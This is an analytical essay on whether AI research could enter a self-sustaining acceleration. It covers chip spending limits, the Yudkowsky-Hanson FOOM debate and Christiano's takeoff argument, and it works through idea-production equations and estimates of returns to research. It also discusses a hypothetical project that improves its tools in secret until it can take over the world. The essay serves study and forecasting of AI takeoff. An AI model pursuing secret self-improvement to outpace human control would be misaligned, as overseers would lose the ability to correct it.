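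Chips may also affect how much a better algorithm is worth. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They give an extreme version of this idea as an equation:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, they don't help until developers get more training compute. The limit on capability is 100 when T is 10 and 400 when T is 20. On this view, early spending on chips raises the level that a later cascade could reach. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

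The main counterargument is that early spending leaves less room to expand later. In Davidson's model, most takeoffs of less than a year happen because developers can cross a small gap by moving a bigger share of the world's chips to one training run. A developer using 1 percent of those chips could make its run a hundred times larger without anyone producing another chip, while one already using half could only double it. Early research may also use up the easiest algorithmic gains.

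The speed of a later cascade of software improvements depends a lot on what early investment buys. Suppose for simplicity that capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that two developers both reach a capability of 1,000. The first has training compute of 100 and algorithmic efficiency of 10, while the second has compute of 10 and efficiency of 100. The cascade should go faster for the first developer, which has ten times the chips and probably many more algorithmic improvements left to find. Spending on large training runs moves a developer towards the first case, and spending on efficiency research moves it towards the second.

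Laboratories do both, and their emphasis on experiments suggests that they are using up algorithmic gains quite quickly. But the chips remain available after the experiments end. Heavy early spending therefore seems more likely to speed up a later cascade than to slow it down, though it would probably also make the cascade less abrupt, because more of the growth would already have happened.

### How long can spending keep growing?

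The large technology companies now invest nearly all the cash they earn. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four biggest spenders took in $498 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, $1.3 billion more than they invested. A year earlier the difference was $144.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent nothing on buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

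The third quarter was worse than the average. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Investors reacted badly to the results, wiping almost $900 billion off the technology giants' market value. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent even though its cloud revenue had grown 39 percent.

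Further growth will thus rely more on outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. The biggest companies can probably borrow much more. In July, the credit-rating agency Moody's considered the balance sheets of the four largest spenders very solid but was more worried about Oracle, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Newcomers are also adding money. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua.

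Companies can't always buy capacity when they want it, as Microsoft's late deliveries and the higher price of memory chips show. Cunningham and colleagues say that a shortage of electricity may also limit the growth of computing power. They cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is only about 12 percent of what four companies plan to invest in 2026 alone, so cancellations have so far slowed the expansion but not stopped it.

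The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, a round figure Davidson used in 2023, and the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.7 percent of that. If their spending doubled every year, it would exceed present world output in a little over seven years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as starting to "run out of GDP". Spending growth has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the rest of the economy grow much faster than the executives in the survey expect.

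## Why might one improvement make the next one easier?

Once spending stops growing so fast, a cascade can continue only if improvements help produce more improvements. In blog posts written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known account of how this might happen. He expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

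### Cascades, cycles and insight

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky looked for reasons why steady effort might suddenly start to achieve much more. One is what he called a cascade, in which one change opens the way to a different one. His main example is a guess about human evolution. Chimpanzees have some ability to model what others will do. Perhaps our ancestors got better at this, which helped them to model themselves. That may have made language possible, and language may have led to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit the rest. Natural selection didn't have to become stronger, because each change made another valuable one possible.

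Yudkowsky's other example is farming. Settled farmers traded repeatedly and kept records of debts, and the records led to writing. Their surpluses also fed cities, where some people could specialise. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. He admitted that it seems very difficult to predict what will cascade.

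A cycle is more regular, because the same step repeats and its output feeds back in as input. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The important number is k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. (It has nothing to do with the k in Ord's growth equation.)

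If k is below 1, every chain of splits dies out, though it may be long. One split then leads, on average, to 1/(1 − k) splits, including the first.

| k | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total splits from one initial split | 1.25 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Several times the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

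Yudkowsky knew that AI research is less regular than a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each step needs a new idea. But he thought one could ask how many further improvements an average improvement sets off. A commenter on the post objected that the reactor story contained nothing Hanson would dispute. The objection seems fair, because the story shows that a small change in the strength of a feedback loop can matter enormously, but gives no evidence that AI research is anywhere near the point where it would.

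Yudkowsky's third mechanism is insight, a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a class of problems easier to solve. One insight can lead to another, but insights don't cycle, because repeating Newton's steps wouldn't produce a calculus that is twice as powerful. He expected progress to jump when AI systems became able to do AI theory themselves.

### Recursion and reinvestment

In recursion, the thing that does the improving also gets improved. Yudkowsky argued in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that this has hardly ever happened. Natural selection improves genes, but genes have only rarely improved natural selection (the invention of sex is one exception). People have invented writing and science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI system that redesigned its own way of thinking would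 change the one part that had always stayed fixed.

Hanson and some readers thought that ordinary technology was already recursive, since people use computers to design computers. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend agrees to try investing, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there, because he has used money to earn more money only once.

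Suppose he starts instead with $100,000 in bonds that pay 5 percent, and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His holding grows by 4 percent a year, doubles in about 18 years and passes $700,000 after 50. If he had spent all the interest, he would still have $100,000. Yudkowsky tests whether a loop is strong by imagining a windfall. It raises the friend's earning power for good if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but makes no lasting difference if he only ever buys $100 of bonds a year.

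An optimising compiler can improve itself once, but that improvement doesn't make the next one easier. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a chip can run, and an optimising one also makes the program faster. If it is run on its own code, it produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler makes exactly the same optimisations as the old one, so a second run gains nothing.

Yudkowsky considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. If the first run makes the compiler 20 percent faster, it can then try 20 percent more optimisations. The next version is therefore 24 percent faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8 percent faster, and so on towards a limit of 25 percent. The first column of the table shows this case, with k at 0.2.

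His other example of a loop that stalled was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It had rules of thumb for solving problems and for inventing new rules, and it could revise even the rules it used to make revisions. It won a championship in the war game Traveller, then ran out of useful changes to make. So even a thoroughly recursive system can stall if its changes aren't good enough to lead to further improvements.

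Yudkowsky applied the windfall test to chip designers too. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, the time they needed to double computing power might fall from 18 months to 17. A commenter who, like Yudkowsky, did not work at Intel objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on old hardware, but Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines could do it.

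The result is very different if the engineers are programs that run on the chips they design. Six doublings in chip speed would then make them work 64 times as fast. This is essentially Solomonoff's toy model again, which Yudkowsky described as unrealistic and not even very interesting, because its minds get faster but not smarter.

Hanson replied under the post that a loop in which each factor promotes the next need not produce accelerating growth, and that the model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving systems would not take off. By then they nearly agreed that the main question was how strong the loop would be.

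### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI system can use its abilities to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, and these improve its abilities further. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) focuses on this process. It calls the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and describes three possibilities in terms of a quantity, k.

- If k is well below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process fizzles out. This would happen if exponentially more effort bought only a steady trickle of improvement.
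- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, with no single system contributing much of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- If k is far above 1 and the gains come back quickly, one system can go from modest abilities to enormous ones before anyone builds a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky believed the last of these, largely because of how human brains evolved. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If intelligence got steeply harder to improve, later gains should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But evolution took less time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection is also a very poor designer, with no foresight, so he expected engineers to improve intelligence more easily.

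One objection is that selection for intelligence may have intensified, hiding diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered with population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. An advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000 gives a 6 percent chance and 875 generations. If later mutations had given a tenth of that advantage, the chance would have been 0.6 percent and the time 8,750 generations. Evolution would then have slowed drastically, which it evidently did not.

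The calculation is about reproductive advantage, though, not intelligence. A slightly wittier person might have had many more children, in which case small mental gains would have spread quickly however hard they were to achieve. Yudkowsky accepted that sexual selection could have had some effect of this kind. Hanson instead thinks, according to the research group AI Impacts, that several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, with no clear change in its basic design. If most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from what people have since learned from one another, the fossil record is much weaker evidence about the returns on a better brain.

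Evolution also stopped at human level, where a takeoff starts. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky saw no reason for improvement to become suddenly harder there, and he added that people are bad at many kinds of thinking. Still, the evidence he relied on most covers levels of intelligence that AI would already have passed.

He acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. He suspected that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment was producing roughly constant progress each year, which he blamed mainly on how people organise research. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that one has to model the causes of each.

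### Would the improvements be small and shared?

Hanson's main objection was that progress rarely comes in big pieces. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the set further, and keep everything secret until it can take over the world. He asked what it would take for an investor to believe this plan.

The nearest real case Robin Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for people who build computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else and could use its tools to improve its tools, as Hanson's hypothetical company UberTool hoped to do. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke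 up. Hanson argued that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. A mouse is useful, but it doesn't make anyone much better at inventing the next device, so the team's inventions did little to help it invent more. This is a good answer to Engelbart as a counterexample, but it leaves Yudkowsky without a historical case of a strong loop.

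In the posts collected in the book, Hanson considered Yudkowsky's suggestion that history speeds up when an invention changes how improvement itself happens, as writing and science did. He thought this didn't fit either of the two great accelerations of recorded history, farming and industry. Farming probably led to writing rather than the other way round, he argued, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote didn't help with the crops. A scientific way of thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He added that being able to change oneself doesn't bring the wisdom to make useful changes, which fairly describes the trouble EURISKO had.

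They argued again in 2016, after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his side. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson accepted that a small team can make a big leap in one product. But he argued that a system with near-human ability at almost every mental task would have to be as broad as a national economy, and that nations grow much more steadily than firms because a nation adds up the work of so many teams. He invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI advance in bigger jumps. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still held that very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful secrets kept for long within one project are each quite rare.

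Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that AI projects had so little in common that they would struggle to use each other's improvements. The more of its own supplies and research a project controls, the more its gains stay inside the project and compound there.

Sharing improvements would not prevent a cascade. If a hundred laboratories published everything, each improvement could help all of them find the next one, and the whole field might accelerate faster than any secretive project could. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that AI could make the world economy double in a month to a year. So Hanson's argument is mainly evidence against one small project leaving the world behind, and much weaker evidence against very fast progress shared by many companies.

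### Would weak self-improvers give a gradual start?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre system will already speed up research and will be valuable enough for many companies to invest in it, so the world will have changed a lot by the time the great one arrives. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is still very fast. He defined it as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, whereas a doubling now takes well over a decade.

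The table for Fermi's reactor gives a way to test this. Suppose that k in AI research starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, and ignore the time each round takes. Feedback at first makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, then five times as fast after three years and ten times as fast after four. These speed-ups would give clear warning before the loop becomes self-sustaining in the fifth year. But if a single discovery takes k from 0.2 to 1.2, the only advance sign is a speed-up of 25 percent, which would be easy to attribute to something else.

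A mediocre system will almost certainly come first, as Christiano says, but how much warning it gives depends on how far k rises at each step. Yudkowsky had already made a similar reply in his 2013 paper. He expected a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through. Some systems might fall in between and improve slowly and steadily, but he thought this range could be narrow, and that any system within it would be moving towards the fast side.

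Yudkowsky thinks the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests that a few changes to a mind can turn modest abilities into world-changing ones. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it is unsurprising that they are useless at both. AI developers, he argued, do select for useful work, and will notice and sell an ability while it is still weak.

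When the two men debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky also doubted that mediocre systems would have much visible effect on world output, because regulation and slow adoption would hold them back. He thought that smooth trends in broad totals were little help in predicting when a particular dangerous ability would appear. He may well be right about this, but Christiano could still be right about research itself, because an AI laboratory has every reason to use a mediocre assistant as soon as it is worth using, whereas a hospital or a building firm may take years.

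### Would the returns run out?

In his 2024 article *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that a long acceleration would be so extraordinary that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence, and that Good, Bostrom and others had not supplied it. He also gave four reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. A process with many parts can go only as fast as the parts that don't speed up. Physical resources run short. Even when computing power grows exponentially, performance on many tasks has improved only linearly.

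His point about evidence is his strongest, because the historical analogies on both sides of this debate are weak. Ideas do get harder to find in many fields, but as with recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, rising difficulty stops an acceleration only if it outpaces the growth in effort. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that Intel had put exponentially more money and researchers into each generation of chips, and that the chips' power had still grown faster than the investment.

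The straight-line argument depends on the units, as claims about recalcitrance do. In chess ratings, for example, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If ten times the computing power always added 400 points, exponentially growing inputs would produce steady gains in points. That looks like diminishing returns, even though the odds of beating a given opponent would grow in proportion to the computing power. For a cascade, the useful measure is again how much research the system gets done.

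Chess also shows that better ideas can improve a program substantially even when extra computing power helps little. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI systems speed up everything except a tenth of the work, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however clever they become. Yudkowsky expected a capable system to get around such bottlenecks, but he gave no general reason why it always could, and Thorstad's objection holds if even one of them lasts long enough.

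### What language models have changed

Hanson's opponents imagined a small team with a single machine. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a project whose resources start out "tiny on a global scale". In 2013 Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy about as much effective computing power as all of humanity applies to a problem like designing better AI. Language models have made the idea of such a small project much less plausible, because the companies that build the best ones need enormous computing clusters.

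Contrary to another prediction, AI projects have turned out to be similar enough to learn from each other. The leading models are mostly variations on one kind of neural network, and methods spread quickly through papers and through people who change jobs. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson's observation that machine learning systems seemed close to each other in ability and were improving gradually. The leading companies are still close rivals.

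Hanson's view of generality, however, has become less convincing. He holds that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and AI Impacts lists this among his main reasons for doubting a sudden jump. But a language model gets much of its ability to translate, write programs and do mathematics from training one large network with one method. That looks more like what Yudkowsky meant by insight. Hanson could reply, with some justification, that the small tools are in the training data because millions of people put them there. If he is right, some of the gain from training on human writing will come only once.

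Christiano's premise has held up best. AI systems began by completing lines of code, then wrote whole programs, and now carry out some experiments, while people still choose most of the problems. Yudkowsky expected a turning point when AI could do AI theory, but so far that ability has arrived gradually. His doubts about the economy still look sound, however. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had not seen AI affect their firm's productivity or employment, while AI laboratories already relied on it for much of their programming.

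We can't infer from any of this what k would be for a system that did most of the research itself. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency came while research staffs and chip supplies were growing fast. We would need different evidence to show that AI systems could keep up that pace with a fixed stock of chips and no additional staff.

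## How strong must the feedback be to sustain itself?

Whether AI systems could keep raising algorithmic efficiency on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. For AI it reads:

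growth rate of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, F is the research effort each year, and θ is a constant. Like Bostrom's ratio, the equation divides effort by difficulty, but researchers can try to measure its exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, such as when two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it, and for the time large groups spend on coordination. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

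The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder. If β is 1, a team of fixed size makes percentage gains half as fast once efficiency has doubled, and if β is 2, it makes them a quarter as fast.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. In their data, American research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year. Over the whole period, effort grew almost thirtyfold, while productivity grew only about two and a half times. If β is above 0, a human workforce of constant size makes slower and slower percentage progress, so progress can accelerate only if effort grows.

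### AI researchers on fixed chips

Suppose AI systems do all the research and nobody adds any chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so F doubles too. Progress speeds up if this extra effort more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

To keep the growth rate constant after A doubles, F^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β, so effort F has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Economists call λ/β the returns to research, or r, which makes the required factor 2^(1/r). The AI systems supply twice the effort after the doubling. If r is 0.5, constant growth requires four times the effort, so progress slows down. If r is 2, it requires only about 1.4 times, and progress speeds up. At r = 1, the AI systems supply exactly the effort required, and the growth rate stays constant.

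Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold. With fully automated research and constant computing power, efficiency grows to infinity in finite time if and only if r is above 1. In Ord's growth equation, p equals 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is.

r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The table below assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

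| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5 | 12 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 1.7 years |

Someone watching the first few doublings could easily fail to tell which side of the threshold AI was on. Three doublings take about 22 months at r = 0.8 and 16 months at r = 1.2, and many other factors could produce a difference of that size.

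r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5, the first three doublings take 6, 5 and 4.2 months instead of 6, 4.2 and 3.

### Fast progress below the threshold

A process with r below 1 will eventually slow down, but AI may improve a great deal first. In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Such an increase in the number of researchers would speed up research whatever the value of r.

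An r below 1 doesn't rule out a year of very rapid progress. Suppose that people have been doubling efficiency every nine months, that AI researchers then supply a hundred times the effort, and that r is 0.5. If λ is 1, progress starts out a hundred times faster, then slows to its old pace after about 13 months, by which time efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If λ is 0.5, the same gain takes just under two years. At the old pace, it would have taken five years. This calculation assumes that a hundred times as many researchers could get enough computing power for their experiments, which is doubtful.

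Feedback below the threshold still speeds up efficiency growth if the supply of chips keeps growing. Let n be the growth rate of computing power and g the growth rate of efficiency. Research effort then grows at n + g, and g settles at r × (n + g), which gives g = rn/(1 − r). Without feedback, g would be rn. The feedback multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − r), the same expression that gave the number of splits in Fermi's reactor. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and r is 0.5, efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year with feedback and 1.8-fold without it.

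### Estimates of r

When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. For the American economy, this gives 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. The method is quick but can give badly wrong estimates. If a team of constant size kept making progress, for example, effort would not grow and the ratio would be infinite, whatever the true value of r.

Erdil and colleagues found a large error of this kind in computer chess, using public records from 2013 to 2024 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests the project completed each day, and converted gains in playing strength into efficiency by counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the quick method gives a ratio of 2.4, far above the threshold. But when they fitted the whole equation,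 allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network to judge positions, r came out at 0.83, somewhat below the threshold.

The estimates for four other kinds of software were based on much less data. Each used a single figure for overall progress, taken from an earlier paper, and a count of the people who had published on the subject. The estimates started from a very broad prior for r, with a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, which the data then narrowed.

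| Field | Best estimate of r | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The spreads in the last four rows are 90 percent ranges. Only SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, have a range entirely above 1, and that estimate is weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for these programs from a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual figure for how fast hardware improves. Computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are closer to modern AI research. Their best estimates are above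 1, but both ranges extend below it.

Even for American productivity, with 66 yearly observations, the estimate's small standard error depends on assuming that research effort speeds up progress at all. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, so the data can't separate λ from β. They can't even rule out that λ is zero, in which case extra research would have made no difference. Most people would accept the assumption, but they would need evidence other than these figures to support it.

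The choice of what to count as effort probably matters more than the statistics. A count of authors leaves out computing power, which computer vision researchers used more of every year. The field's figures imply that the number of authors nearly doubled each year. If the computing power available for experiments tripled each year and deserves half the weight, effort grew faster than the count of authors suggests, and the simple ratio falls from about 1.45 to 1.1. Counting only the people on a new field's leading projects can make r look too small, because their number grows much faster than the number of people who work on related problems.

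Forethought compared progress in several areas of software with growth in the number of researchers and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that r is above 1. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same kind of evidence as the table and likewise leaves out computing power. Forethought treats the shortage of chips for experiments as a separate obstacle and expects developers to find ways around it.

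Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill addressed this problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to a machine-written summary posted under a copy of the article, they used figures for AI laboratories in which efficiency grows threefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures put r just below 1. More AI researchers would add labour but not computing power for experiments, so the summary cuts the effective returns by another factor of three. Ho and Whitfill wanted laboratories to test the assumptions directly, for instance by giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

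All these estimates describe research by people. Applying them to AI systems that do research assumes that those systems would duplicate each other's work, and find new ideas harder to come by, at the same rate as people do.

### A condition with three elasticities

The condition r > 1 applies when AI systems do all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced this simple link between efficiency and effort with two links that someone could measure. They combined human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity of research effort, F, and derived this condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

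r × e(F,C) × e(C,A) > 1

As before, C is capability, and e(F,C) is the percentage rise in F when C rises by 1 percent. This is the first of the three channels in the larger model, with the money loops excluded. In the simple case with fixed chips, the last two terms multiply to 1, leaving only r.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because its zero point is arbitrary, they defined C as the exponential of the index, so that each extra point multiplies C by the same factor. The size of a point doesn't affect the answer, so this measure avoids the problem of scale in Bostrom's equation. If Epoch made its points half as big, each improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many points, but each point would add half as much research effort.

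The calibration takes a few steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, and so does research effort. That makes r equal to 1.
2. Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. If a doubling of efficiency is worth the same, e(C,A) is 6.5.
3. The product exceeds 1 if e(F,C) is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent.

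Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. So Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be even smaller.

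Besides relying on self-reports, the comparison is rough because the survey appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The uplift and the 16 points therefore don't refer to exactly the same improvement.

### How easily the verdict changes

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 2.5-fold a year for the main training stage of the largest models, 3.5-fold for the whole development process and, from the most recent source, tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that nearly all the evidence points to very fast progress, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

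The next table repeats the calibration with other growth rates. The last column gives the strength of the loop if each index point adds 9 percent to research effort. A value above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent | 0.5 |
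| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 7-fold | 0.6 | 27 percent | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 7-fold | 1.2 | 13 percent | 0.7 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the engineers' 9 percent exceeds it. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, because it means the same progress took more work. Sevenfold growth in effort is plausible for 2026, given OpenAI's hundredfold rise in coding inference within six months. If inference grew at that pace and made up a tenth of research spending, while everything else tripled each year, total effort would grow almost sevenfold a year.

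The third row probably overstates the feedback because it combines figures from different periods. The threefold estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, before coding agents used much computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues paired it with growth in staff and chips from around the same time. The tenfold estimate is from 2026. If laboratories are improving algorithms that fast, they are probably putting in much more effort than they did in 2024, as in the last row.

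The 9 percent figure could also be wrong in either direction. It relies on self-reporting, and it doesn't account for research inputs other than labour. If labour accounts for a third of the effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent for each index point. The loop's strength would then be about 0.2.

But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Suppose AI had made research 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The last six points would then have added nearly 18 percent each, enough to meet the condition in its original form. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an increase. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 was too small to help with research.

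They also suggest a way to estimate e(F,C) without asking engineers. A company can often get the same result from one good model as from many runs of a weaker one. Earlier work on this trade-off implies that one more point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. Assuming companies divide their money sensibly, multiplying that figure by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on all research effort. If the share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent. For each point to add 15 percent, inference would need to take up 50 to 100 percent of research spending.

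That estimate relies on a 2023 study of much older models and on a guess at the share spent on inference, but it roughly agrees with the 3 percent from adjusting the engineers' answer. Together, the two estimates suggest that the feedback in 2026 is further below the threshold than the comparison of 9 with 15 implies. They also suggest that the feedback would strengthen most if AI labour became a much larger part of research.

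The two METR researchers among the economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Such an acceleration could happen even if the loop is weak today, because the condition describes the strength of the feedback at one moment, and each of the condition's three terms can change.

The terms can also fall. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's full speed, AI systems can double its efficiency once and then have nothing left to gain there. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives some evidence of this. AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on a run. Human contributors made much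 steadier progress with extra spending, at an estimated $2,500 or so for each further 1 percent improvement. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it may not be typical. If it is, new ideas become harder to find more quickly for today's AI systems than for people, and estimates of r from human research are too high for those systems.

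## What if the system can do only part of the research?

In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the agents soon stopped finding improvements, while people kept finding more. The condition r > 1 doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that AI systems do all the research. For now they do only part of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

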